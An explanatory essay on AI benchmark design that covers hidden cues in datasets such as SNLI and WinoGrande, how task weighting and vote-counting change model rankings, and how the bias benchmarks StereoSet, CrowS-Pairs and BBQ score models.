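A high score on a partial-input test shows that the dataset contains a cue, but not that any particular system uses it when the whole item is available. A low score doesn't rule out cues, because some can be detected only by comparing both halves of an item. For example, in SNLI, 8.8% of the true sentences used only words from the caption, compared with 0.2% of the others. A program could exploit this difference by comparing the words in the two sentences, without understanding either.

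The makers of the general-knowledge quiz could run a partial-input test in an afternoon by deleting the questions, keeping the four options and asking a system to choose. A score well above the 25% expected from guessing would mean that the options contained clues to the correct answer.

The systems in these studies were trained on one part of a dataset and tested on another, so they could learn the habits of its writers. Chatbots are often tested without such training, which makes it harder for them to exploit habits peculiar to one dataset unless its items have leaked into their training data. But that data probably contains many other multiple-choice tests, so a chatbot could still learn cues that these tests share, such as correct answers tending to be longer than wrong ones.

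### Testing every word

Partial-input tests show that cues exist but don't identify them. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a statistical test for individual words. It compares how often a word appears with a label to how often it would if the word and label were unrelated:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance. SNLI has three equally common labels, so p₀ is 1/3.

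Suppose a word occurs in 400 items, and 200 of them have the label "definitely false". Chance would give about 133. The share p is 0.5, so the numerator is 0.5 − 0.333, or 0.167. The denominator is the square root of 0.222/400, or 0.0236. Dividing gives a z of about 7.1, so the share is about seven standard errors above chance.

SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, so accepting a one-in-a-hundred risk of a false alarm for each would produce around 280 false alarms on average. Gardner and colleagues therefore applied a strict correction, which raises the threshold for z to about 5. The z for the word in the example is still above this threshold. The test also works for cues other than words. For the quiz in which the longest of four options is correct 70 times in 100, z is 10.4.

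A high z is strong evidence that a cue exists, but doesn't mean that the cue is very useful:

| Occurrences of the word | Share with one label | z |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1.1 |
| 400 | 50% | 7.1 |
| 40,000 | 36% | 11.3 |

The first word's pattern could easily be due to chance. The third word's pattern is almost certainly real, but a program that relied on it would be right only 36% of the time. Many of the highest-scoring words in SNLI are like the third word, including "for", "to" and "there".

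Gardner and colleagues argue that even these weak cues affect systems. They gave a trained model single words as input and compared the 50 words most strongly associated with each label with the 50 least associated. On average, the model assigned the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the most strongly associated words. However, a single word is a very unnatural input, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may treat these words differently in a full sentence.

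They also offer a simple model of how careful writers can create cues. In the model, people write film reviews, half positive and half negative, and the word "amazing" would be equally common in both if writers discarded nothing. But whenever a writer thinks of a negative review containing "amazing", they discard it with probability r and think of another. The share of reviews containing "amazing" that are positive is then 1/(2 − r). If writers discard one in five of these negative reviews, the share is about 56%.

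With 100 occurrences of "amazing", z would be only 1.1, and the team would probably not notice the bias. With 10,000 occurrences, z would be 11. Collecting more reviews from the same people therefore makes the bias easier to detect and easier for a system to learn, but doesn't remove it. Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, because their preferences partly cancel out, but habits that most writers share will remain, including any they picked up from the instructions.

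### Filtering out predictable items

A team can remove every item whose answer a simple program can predict too easily, without searching for particular cues. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm for this called AFLite. WinoGrande, the common-sense test mentioned earlier, imitates an older set of puzzles. In a typical one, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the system has to decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase.

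The team first tried to prevent cues. Each worker had to include a word from a randomly assigned how-to article, which made the topics much more varied. The workers wrote 77,000 questions, and other workers judged about 53,000 of them valid. The team then ran AFLite:

1. It trained a language model called RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and set these aside. It used the model to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers.
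2. It picked 10,000 questions at random and trained a very simple program to predict their answers from the numbers. The program then predicted the answers to the rest. The team repeated this 64 times with different random picks.
3. For each question, it calculated how often the predictions were right, counting only the runs in which the question was not among the 10,000.
4. It removed up to 500 questions with the highest scores, provided that each score was at least 75%.
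5. It repeated steps 2 to 4 until fewer than 500 questions qualified for removal or fewer than 10,000 remained.

At the start, a question would be left out of the training set in about 50 of the 64 runs. If the program answered the question correctly in 45 of those runs, the question would score 90% and probably be removed. The final dataset had 12,282 questions.

One pair of removed questions asked what "them" refers to in a sentence about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because it found them exciting or, in the other version, dull. Sakaguchi and colleagues consider this a hidden cue, because a program can match the positive word to the toy the monkey liked. But people may well reason similarly, and knowing that we like exciting things is arguably common sense. AFLite removes predictable questions whether the reason they are predictable is good or bad.

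*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied AFLite to SNLI and other datasets. RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Training on a random sample of the same size gave 88.3%, so the smaller amount of training data was not the main cause. When RoBERTa received only the second sentence, its accuracy fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, which is still well above chance, so some cues remained.

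Some evidence suggests that the filter removed real cues and not just easy items. A less heavily filtered version of SNLI kept only a third of the training items, yet RoBERTa models trained on it did better than those trained on the full dataset on a separate test designed to catch systems that rely on overlapping words. On one part of that test, accuracy rose from 28% to 46%. Results on several other tests changed little.

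But human accuracy on SNLI also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that the filter may have removed some items that were easy for good reasons. It could also have raised the share of wrong labels, because a mislabelled item looks hard when a program's sensible prediction doesn't match its label. However, when the researchers added wrong labels to an artificial dataset, AFLite removed most of them.

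Filtering can also create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues considered removing every "definitely false" sentence that contained "no". The word would then appear mostly in sentences with the other two labels, so a system could use it to rule out "definitely false".

### Balanced pairs and contrast sets

A team can also weaken a cue by adding items in which the same cue appears with a different answer. In the first version of VQA, a benchmark of questions about pictures, systems could guess many answers from the question alone. The second version paired each question with another picture that required a different answer. The answer to "Who is wearing glasses?", for example, might be "man" for one picture and "woman" for the other. A program that receives only the question must give the same answer both times, so it can be right on at most half of the items.

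WinoGrande's workers also wrote their questions in pairs, changing a word or so between the two to reverse the answer. In the example above, changing "large" to "small" makes the suitcase the right answer. But AFLite partly undid this pairing by sometimes removing only one question of a pair, and about a third of the questions in the filtered dataset no longer have a partner.

Contrast sets apply the same idea to an existing test. Experts make small changes to an item, usually so that the right answer changes, and check whether a system's answer changes too. Researchers can give credit only when a system gets the whole set right. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing gets an average of 50% of single questions right but only 25% of pairs. If the correct answers in each pair differ, a system that relies on an unchanged cue gets no pairs right, because it gives the same answer both times.

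Gardner and colleagues used their word test to check whether edits of this kind had removed cues from two datasets. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, many words were originally associated with the answer "yes", but almost none had a detectable association with it in the edited questions. The edits made no apparent difference in IMDb, a set of film reviews.

Gardner and colleagues' explanation is that edits should change the label about half the time. In BoolQ, 43% of edits did so for the typical word, while in IMDb all of them did. Someone who has to turn a positive review into a negative one will probably replace "amazing" with "terrible", so each word still appears with its usual label. The mathematical argument for changing the label half the time assumes that editors choose which words to change independently of whether the label changes. Gardner and colleagues admit that real editors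 don't work this way, and recommend repeating the word test after editing.

A dataset that researchers rearrange to defeat cues can still have cues of its own. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) calls VQA-CP a "cautionary tale" for this reason. Researchers had made VQA-CP by redistributing VQA's items between the training and test sets.

### Writing items against a live model

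For some benchmarks, people write items while a model answers them, and keep the ones it gets wrong. If the model relies on a cue, the writers can discover this and write items where the cue leads to the wrong answer. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) used this method in three rounds for the same task as SNLI. Dynabench, an online platform that opened in 2020, extended it to several other tasks.

RoBERTa, trained on *Adversarial NLI*'s own training data, scored 71% on the first round and 43% on each of the other two. In the last two rounds, a version given only the second sentence of each pair scored almost as high (42.6% and 41.5%), so the first sentence hardly helped RoBERTa. Random guessing would score about 33%, so some cues seem to have survived in the second sentences even though the writers were trying to write examples that a model would get wrong.

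The difference between the rounds also shows a problem with the method. The writers tried to fool BERT, an older model, in the first round and versions of RoBERTa in the later rounds. RoBERTa's low scores may therefore be partly due to people having selected questions it would get wrong.

### How filtering can distort comparisons

Suppose systems A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. To make the test harder, a team removes every question that A gets right. A scores 0% on the remaining 200 questions, while B scores about 80%. The benchmark now favors B, even though the two systems are equally good.

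AFLite is less extreme, because it removes questions that simple programs can predict and does not test the full model on each one. Results from Le Bras and colleagues suggest that the choice of model still matters. They made three filtered versions of SNLI, each using a different model to turn the items into numbers, and tested several systems on each version:

| System | Original SNLI | Filtered with an older model | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
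|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa's lead | 1.3 points | 4.2 points | 9.6 points | 5.6 points |

RoBERTa's lead was largest when the team filtered with BERT, as one would expect if filtering with a model puts that model at a disadvantage. But the systems were also trained on different data in each column, so the filtered test items may not explain the whole difference. Although RoBERTa came first every time, a shift of several points could easily reorder systems with closer scores.

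Filtering with several different models would spread the disadvantage among them, though a new kind of system might still benefit from being unlike all of them. A team can also publish scores on the unfiltered items so readers can see how much the filter changed the results.

### Whether to remove every correlation

Gardner and colleagues define cues strictly. They argue that no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding, because a word's effect depends on context. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a reviewer can also use it sarcastically. They accept that a company that only wants to sort reviews accurately should use the word as a cue, but they think a test of understanding has to prevent this shortcut.

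Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words does not go far enough to remove all cues, and that going further eventually destroys the dataset. They give an example with four short reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Every word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a system could memorise the four phrases without learning what "not" does. It might then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". To prevent this, the team would have to balance pairs of words too, so that "very good" appeared in negative reviews as often as in positive ones. By the same reasoning, it would have to balance groups of three words, then four, up to the length of the longest review. Nothing in any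 review would then predict its label, so a system could not learn to classify reviews from the dataset.

Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a dataset can be free of hidden cues and still contain enough to learn from. They doubt that we should want such a dataset. People often have to interpret sentences without the full context, so they rely on what is usually true. Someone who hears that a friend received a gift will assume that the friend is pleased, although the gift might have been a disappointment. A system trained only on perfectly balanced data would not learn such assumptions.

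Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race in which dataset makers use stronger models to filter their items, and developers then build still stronger models that solve the filtered datasets. The best score on HellaSwag rose from 47% when the dataset appeared to 93% within a year or two, and on WinoGrande it rose from 79% to 90%. These gains could come from better common sense or from subtler cues, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. Schwartz and Stanovsky propose instead to give systems more context, let them decline to answer when it is insufficient, and rely less on training them with large task-specific datasets.

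Their argument against removing every correlation is convincing, and they agree that balancing can remove some harmful ones. Most of their argument also concerns training data. A test can include unusual cases, such as a disappointing gift, without preventing systems from learning the usual ones from their training data.

### Deciding which correlations are faults

If some correlations should stay, a team needs a way to choose which ones. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that the strength of a correlation isn't enough to decide this. A word can be correlated with a label even if changing the word wouldn't change the label. For example, if critics like most of a director's films, the director's name will appear mainly in positive reviews, but replacing it with another name doesn't make a review less positive. Conversely, "not" isn't correlated with either label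 in the four short reviews above, but deleting it from "not good" reverses the meaning.

Nearly every word has some correlation with the labels, so Eisenstein concludes that people need knowledge of the subject to identify which correlations are harmful. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) builds on this by separating words that have no effect on the label, like the director's name, from words that affect it in combination with others, like "not". It argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. A system should ignore the director's name, but ignoring "not" would cause worse mistakes than relying on it too much.

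Whether an association counts as a hidden cue also depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. In a general-knowledge quiz, the association between Australia and Canberra is part of what is being tested, while an association between long options and correct answers is a fault. A question about the colour of a banana in a photograph is a harder case, since most people could answer "yellow" without looking. This is a serious flaw if the benchmark is meant to measure vision, but it matters less if it is meant to measure how well a system combines vision with knowledge of the world. A picture of a green banana would test whether the system used the image.

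Once a team has decided which correlations are faults, it can test whether a system depends on them. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two kinds of test. An invariance test changes something that should not matter and checks that the system's answer stays the same. A sensitivity test makes a small change that alters the correct answer and checks that the system's answer changes too. For an invariance test, the quiz team could lengthen the wrong options without making them more plausible and rerun the quiz. If a system's score fell from 71% to 50%, option length had probably contributed to the original score. If the score stayed at 71%, the system was probably not relying on the cue, even though the dataset contained it.

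## How task weighting changes model rankings

Suppose model A scores 90 on topic X and 50 on topic Y, while model B scores 80 on both. If X has a share w of the total weight, A's overall score is 90w + 50(1 − w), or 50 + 40w. B's is 80 whatever w is. A therefore leads if X has more than 75% of the weight, and B leads if X has less.

Suppose model A scores 90 on topic X and 50 on topic Y, while model B scores 80 on both. Most teams would give each topic half the weight, and B would win by 80 to 70. Equal weighting is still a choice, because the result depends on how the team counts topics. If the team splits X into four subtopics, and each model scores the same on all four as it did on X, then X makes up four of the five topics and gets 80% of the weight. Without any change in either model's answers, A now wins by 82 to 80.

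Real benchmarks contain weights of this kind. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and *Datasets* counts 118 dog breeds among them. Each category has equal weight, so dogs make up about 12% of a system's score and people 0.3%. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the organisers added 90 of the breeds to make the test harder, because systems would have to notice fine differences. The weights therefore don't reflect how important the organisers thought dogs and people were.

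Tasks with widely spread scores can also count for more in an average. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Atari video games, where researchers divide an AI player's score by a typical human score. In a few games, such as Atlantis, the best AI players score orders of magnitude higher than humans, so those games dominate the average. Many researchers now report the median instead, which can rank the players differently.

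Weights can change how two models rank only if each model beats the other on some topic. If B scored 92 on X instead of 80, it would beat A on both topics, and no choice of weights could put A first.

### Whether a principle can set the weights

A team cannot avoid choosing topics by counting every possible problem equally. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for machine learning in 1996, shows why.

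Suppose a program is given the answers to three yes-or-no questions and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible sets of four answers. If the first three answers are all "yes", only two of the 16 sets fit, one ending in "yes" and one in "no", so any prediction is right for one set and wrong for the other. The same is true whatever the first three answers are. Averaged over all 16 sets, a program is therefore right half the time whether it continues the pattern, predicts the opposite or always predicts "no". The theorem extends this result to all learning methods. If every possible problem has equal weight, they all make the same average number of errors on new cases.

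A benchmark can rank learning methods only if it gives some problems more weight than others. Even if it included every possible problem, its designers would need to decide how much each one counts.

The theorem gives all possible problems equal weight, and this assumption is its weak point as a guide to practice. Nearly all possible problems have no pattern, like a long list of answers chosen by coin toss. Nobody needs a system that does well on those, and experience gives us good reason to expect patterns in the problems we do face. The theorem therefore doesn't mean that all methods are equally good. But giving more weight to problems with patterns still leaves many possible weightings to choose from.

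Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a precise version of this preference in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They measure an agent's intelligence by how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, and an environment μ can be a maze, a game or anything else that gives rewards and that a program can simulate. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one in a million. This approach is attractive because no committee has to pick the topics, but no general method can calculate K exactly, so it is more a definition of intelligence than a test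 anyone could run.

However, the length of a program depends on the programming language, which theorists call the reference machine, and somebody has to choose it. Suppose topics X and Y are two environments. If X takes 10 bits in one language and Y takes 12, X has four times the weight of Y, or 80% of the total, and A wins. If both take 11 bits in another language, the weights are equal and B wins. The lengths in two languages can differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them, but even a 20-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of about a million.

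In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed and from which he and Legg derived the measure. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses AIXI's own reference machine, but it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the test uses a different one. Any agent that a computer could run, however stupid, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. On such a machine, the shortest programs describe worlds that reward exactly what that agent does and punish everything else.

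Such languages are probably too contrived for anyone to use in good faith, but excluding them requires a rule for telling natural languages from contrived ones, and Leike and Hutter describe the choice of machine as a long-standing open question. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that an agent has the maximum score if and only if it acts optimally according to the weights used in the test. The measure is therefore also circular, since it ranks agents partly by whether they share the test designer's assumptions about which worlds are likely.

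Weights are not arbitrary once the purpose is clear. If 80% of the questions that a firm's staff ask are about X, A will make fewer mistakes than B, with an average of 18 per 100 questions compared with 20. But if a mistake about Y is twice as harmful to the firm as a mistake about X, B is the better choice. The firm can find the share of questions about each topic by counting them, but it has to use judgment to decide how harmful each kind of mistake is.

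### Tasks as voters

A team could also ignore the size of the scores and use only the order of the models on each task. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares such a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. HELM, the set of language-model tests mentioned earlier, ranks models this way, by how often they beat other models, so nobody has to decide whether a point in mathematics is worth a point in translation.

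Elections have problems of their own. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, here called C, D and E, before a fourth model, F, enters:

| Number of tasks | Order before F enters | Order after F enters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | C, D, E | C, D, F, E |
| 3 | D, E, C | D, F, E, C |
| 2 | E, C, D | E, C, D, F |

At first C and D tie for first place. Each wins 10 of its 18 comparisons, while E wins 7. When F is added, it loses to D on all nine tasks but beats C on three. D now leads with 19 wins to C's 16, even though the order of C, D and E on each task has not changed and C still beats D on six of the nine.

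The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every voting system has some flaw of this sort. In Zhang and Hardt's version for benchmarks, no method that uses only the order of the models can meet all of these conditions when there are three or more models:

- No single task determines the whole ranking.
- If every task puts one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
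- The method works for any combination of task results.

Counting wins breaks the third condition, as the example shows. Averaging the scores would stop an added model like F from reordering the others, because a model's average doesn't depend on which other models are included. But an average uses the size of the scores as well as their order, which brings back the assumption that a point on one task is equal to a point on another. Arrow's theorem therefore means that a team has to either break one of the conditions or make an assumption like this one, not that fair rankings are impossible.

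### Diversity and stability

Arrow's theorem does not establish how much rankings move in practice, so Zhang and Hardt measured this for 18 benchmarks. Their measure of diversity is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings look random. To measure stability in benchmarks that average scores, they calculated how replacing some of each task's labels with random ones would change the ranking, and searched for the mix of original and random labels that would reorder the models most.

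The more diverse benchmarks were much less stable (the correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96). SuperGLUE, a successor to GLUE, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst mixture reversed the order of 12% of model pairs. OpenLLM, a leaderboard that combined six different tests, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst mixture reversed 54%. As a check, Zhang and Hardt split ImageNet's categories at random into 20 "tasks", and the ranking of models hardly changed.

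Zhang and Hardt call the random labels an irrelevant change because they should leave the order of the models on each task as it was. But they can change which model has the higher average. Randomising 80% of the labels for Y shrinks model B's lead there from 30 points to 6, which is less than model A's 10-point lead on X, so A moves ahead. Giving Y a fifth of its former weight would have exactly the same effect. The experiment is therefore a search for the most disruptive weights, and it could reduce a task to 1% of its weight or less. Few teams would choose such weights. Under a milder limit, where every task kept at least half its labels, the worst mixture for OpenLLM reversed the order of 13% of model pairs. One model still moved by 45% of the length of the table, or about 45 places out of 100.

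For benchmarks that count wins, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and looked for weaker models that would reorder them if added. On more than half of the 11 benchmarks, a top model could move by at least half the length of the group. That can be a small change, because seven of the benchmarks had only 26 models each, so the top fifth was about five models and half its length was two places.

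The trade-off between task diversity and ranking stability is mostly arithmetic. Weights can change the overall ranking only when tasks rank the models in different orders. A team can therefore get a stable ranking by testing the same thing 20 times, but the benchmark then covers only that one thing.

### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani and colleagues made a simpler change by leaving some tasks out. They ranked 55 language models by their average score on every possible selection of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners. The ordered lists of the top three or top five models differed between almost all of these 70 selections.

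Results were similar in other fields. VTAB is a set of 19 image tasks in three groups: ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and scenes that mostly come from computer simulations. Among 32 models, a different one scored highest in each group. On Long Range Arena, which tests how models handle long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks the researchers listed separately.

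That last result follows from averaging, which helps all-rounders like model B. Dehghani and colleagues point out that many users don't need an all-rounder. A hospital that wants to sort medical scans, for example, doesn't need a model that can also recognise flowers.

The word "lottery" may overstate the role of luck. Many of the 55 language models were variants of the same design, and models with nearly equal scores swap places easily. The study counted different orders without testing whether the gaps between models were larger than chance would produce. Also, 49 of the 55 models never came first on any selection of four tasks.

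### Rebuilding ImageNet

The best evidence that designers' choices matter less than critics fear comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures from Flickr with upload dates similar to those of the original images, and gave online workers nearly the same instructions. They ran existing models on 10,000 new images.

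Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The model that had been first, with 82.9%, came third with 72.2%, in what was practically a tie with the new leader. AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the boom in deep learning, was 64th on both tests. A straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The slope means that the newest models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. Researchers had been tuning models on the old test for almost a decade, so if the models had merely learned to do well on those particular pictures, the newest should have lost the most.

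Recht and colleagues traced much of the drop to a detail that few readers of a leaderboard would think to ask about. Workers saw a grid of pictures and clicked on those that belonged to a category. The team made three tests from the same pool of pictures, using different rules about how many workers had to click on a picture:

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average share of workers who clicked | Change in average accuracy |
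|---|---|---|
| Match the original test's shares | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% clicked | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Most clicked in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

Although the team had checked the labels in all three, the choice of rule moved the average score by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the neural networks that came after AlexNet. The rule therefore matters a great deal to a claim that a system is "83% accurate at recognising objects", but mostly doesn't affect whether one system is better than another.

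The new pictures still came from the same source and had the same categories. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could make it at the same scale. It has 1,000 categories, none in ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. A program chose the images from a huge web collection by their captions alone, and no human checked the labels, so many are wrong. Another program could identify which dataset an image came from with 97% accuracy.

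Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine network designs from scratch on ImageNot. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in the same order. Their relative improvements over AlexNet were also nearly the same on both datasets (a correlation of 0.99). Because the researchers knew which order to expect, they fixed the amount of tuning for each design in advance.

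This result weakens the suspicion that ImageNet's peculiar categories decided which designs won. It provides less evidence about path dependence, because the designs compared had already succeeded on ImageNet. The comparison could not include designs that might have emerged if everyone had worked on ImageNot since 2009. Salaudeen and Hardt also warn against extending the result to other uses of benchmarks, such as measuring a model's capabilities.

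### Where the order breaks down

ImageNet and ImageNot both consist of pictures from the web, labelled with English nouns. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested 19 network designs on six sets of images collected for practical purposes, such as finding diseased cassava leaves or identifying animals photographed by automatic cameras. Among designs with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet, ten extra points on ImageNet came with a gain of roughly half a point or less on four of the six sets.

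Of these four tasks, a lack of room for improvement may explain the results on one set of satellite pictures, where most designs scored about 99%. It doesn't explain the results on a test of eye disease in diabetics, because the winners of a public competition had scored well above the designs in the study by using extra data and making other changes to the training. When Fang and colleagues made similar changes, a small network did slightly better than a larger one of the same family, even though the larger one does better on ImageNet.

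Model rankings on ImageNet also become less reliable near the top. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reassessed the labels and compared models' scores on the original and corrected versions. For the weaker half of the models, gains on the original labels came with nearly equal gains on the corrected ones. The link was weaker among the better models, so their gains on the original labels were a poor guide to real improvement.

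Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not claims about how accurate they are in general. They also have doubts about the ImageNet competition's scoring rule, which gave a system five guesses per picture and counted a success if one matched the label. For a picture labeled "miniature schnauzer", a system that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" gets full credit, while one that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, even if the picture also shows a mailbox and a street sign. Most changes to the scoring rule don't alter the rankings, though the gaps between models can shrink.

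### Rankings of language models

Desai and colleagues provide the broadest recent evidence on language models. Of their 56 benchmarks, 48 gave rankings reliable enough to analyse. Because tests of different abilities ranked models similarly, moderate changes in the tests' weights should seldom reorder models that are far apart. Weights matter more in a combined safety score, as they do in the comparison of A and B. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to wrongly refuse more harmless ones, so their safety ranking would depend on how the team weighted the two kinds of test.

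Benchmarks can also rank models similarly for reasons other than measuring the same ability. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks produced more similar rankings if they measured the same concept, but sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted similarity about twice as strongly. Among pairs in which only one test used an AI judge, sharing a concept no longer predicted similarity.

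Model size is another possible cause. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that one dominant factor lay behind the scores on a large leaderboard and appeared to be a proxy for model size. Large models do better than small ones on almost every task, so a leaderboard with models of very different sizes will look stable under most weights. The weights may matter much more to a buyer choosing between two models of similar size.

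Averaging task results into a benchmark score also hides differences between agents. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analyses the results of 16 AI agent systems on thousands of tasks from dozens of benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 67% of the variation in benchmark scores, but only 32% of the variation on individual tasks. Two agents can therefore rank similarly on most benchmarks but succeed at quite different tasks.

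### Stable rankings and neutrality

If several tests built in different ways rank two systems in the same order, the choice of pictures or questions is unlikely to explain the result. A stable ranking is therefore good evidence that the tests are impartial between the systems, at least across the kinds of test that researchers have tried. The designers' choices may still express values, even if they did not decide the order.

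A stable ranking is not evidence that systems work equally well for different groups of people. Suppose three face-recognition systems score 95, 90 and 85 on people with light skin, and 75, 70 and 65 on people with dark skin. Every possible weighting of the two groups gives the same ranking, yet all three systems score 20 points lower on people with dark skin. Hidden cues can also raise scores without changing the ranking. The three systems that Gururangan and colleagues tested ranked in the same order on easy and hard items, although cues had probably raised all their scores.

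A stable ranking is also of little help to a regulator who sets a pass mark. If the law required 75% accuracy, the leading systems in Recht and colleagues' study would have passed on the original ImageNet test and failed on the rebuilt one, although they ranked in almost the same order on both.

When a ranking depends on task weights, a team can publish the weight at which the leader changes. "Model A leads if task X counts for more than 75%" takes no more space than "Model B wins by 80 to 70", and readers who care mainly about task X can use it.

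## Benchmarks that test models for social and political bias

A ranking can be stable even if every system in it treats one group worse than another, so developers also use benchmarks designed to find bias directly. Before they can score anything, the makers of these benchmarks have to decide which answer counts as unbiased, a decision that a quiz about capital cities doesn't require. Suppose a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths lesson, and someone asks a model which of them is bad at maths. The model could answer that it doesn't know, name each child half the time, or go by average exam results. People who disagree about what bias is could defend any of these as the unbiased answer.

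### Choosing between two sentences

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks from 2020, test whether a language model prefers a sentence that fits a stereotype to a similar one that doesn't. StereoSet also includes an unrelated sentence, to check that the model prefers sentences that make sense. Manduru and Domeniconi (2025) explain in *Beyond Bias Scores* that both benchmarks treat a score of 0.5 as neutral, which means that an unbiased model prefers the stereotype exactly half the time. A model that chose at random would therefore be rated unbiased, and so would a model with strong prejudices against half of the groups and equally strong prejudices in favour of the rest.

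Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined the items in these two benchmarks and two others. They often could not tell which stereotype a pair of sentences tested, or why preferring one sentence would harm anybody. Some supposed stereotypes were harmless or simply true. A model that expects salmon to be Norwegian rather than Brazilian, for example, has probably learned a fact about where salmon is farmed. Some pairs differed in more than the group mentioned, so a model might have preferred one sentence for an unrelated reason, and others contained spelling or grammar mistakes. Listing these faults doesn't show how much they change a model's score, but it does show that many items fail to measure what the benchmarks are meant to measure.

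### BBQ's two kinds of question

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains questions about two people and gives the model a third option, "unknown". Its accuracy scores ranked models much as reasoning benchmarks do.

In the ambiguous version of the maths example, the text mentions only that a girl and a boy stayed to talk to the teacher, so the correct answer is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds which child found the class too easy and which was afraid of failing, so the text provides the answer. The facts fit the stereotype in half of the disambiguated versions and contradict it in the other half.

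Each version comes with two questions: who is bad at maths, and who is good at it. Using both distinguishes a model that applies the stereotype that girls are bad at maths from one that answers "the girl" both times because it favours that wording.

The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) has 58,492 questions, made by filling 325 templates with different groups. The questions cover nine categories, most of them from US rules against employment discrimination, plus two combinations of categories. Each template comes with a source that documents the stereotype or the harm it does.

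"Unknown" remains the correct answer even when the groups differ on average. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that older people are more likely to have trouble hearing, but a text that mentions a 78-year-old doesn't establish that this person does. Most people would probably accept this rule for judging an individual, though it would be a poor one for answering a question about hearing loss in the population.

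### How BBQ calculates bias

BBQ has one bias score for each kind of question:

s_DIS = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

s_AMB = (1 − accuracy) × s_DIS

For s_AMB, both parts of the formula use only the ambiguous questions. A stereotyped answer is "the girl" when the question is who is bad at maths, or "the boy" when it is who is good. s_DIS is 1 if all the named answers fit the stereotype and −1 if they all go against it. A model that reads every disambiguated text correctly scores 0, because the facts fit the stereotype half the time.

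On ambiguous questions, naming either person is wrong. Multiplying by the share of wrong answers gives a lower score to a model that usually says "unknown". But the result can be surprising. Suppose two models answer 100 ambiguous questions:

| | "Unknown" | Stereotyped | Against the stereotype | s_AMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 15 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 40 | 33 | 27 | 0.06 |

Model A scores 0.2 × (2 × 15/20 − 1) = 0.10, and model B scores 0.6 × (2 × 33/60 − 1) = 0.06. Model B looks less biased, although it gives more than twice as many stereotyped answers (33 compared with 15).

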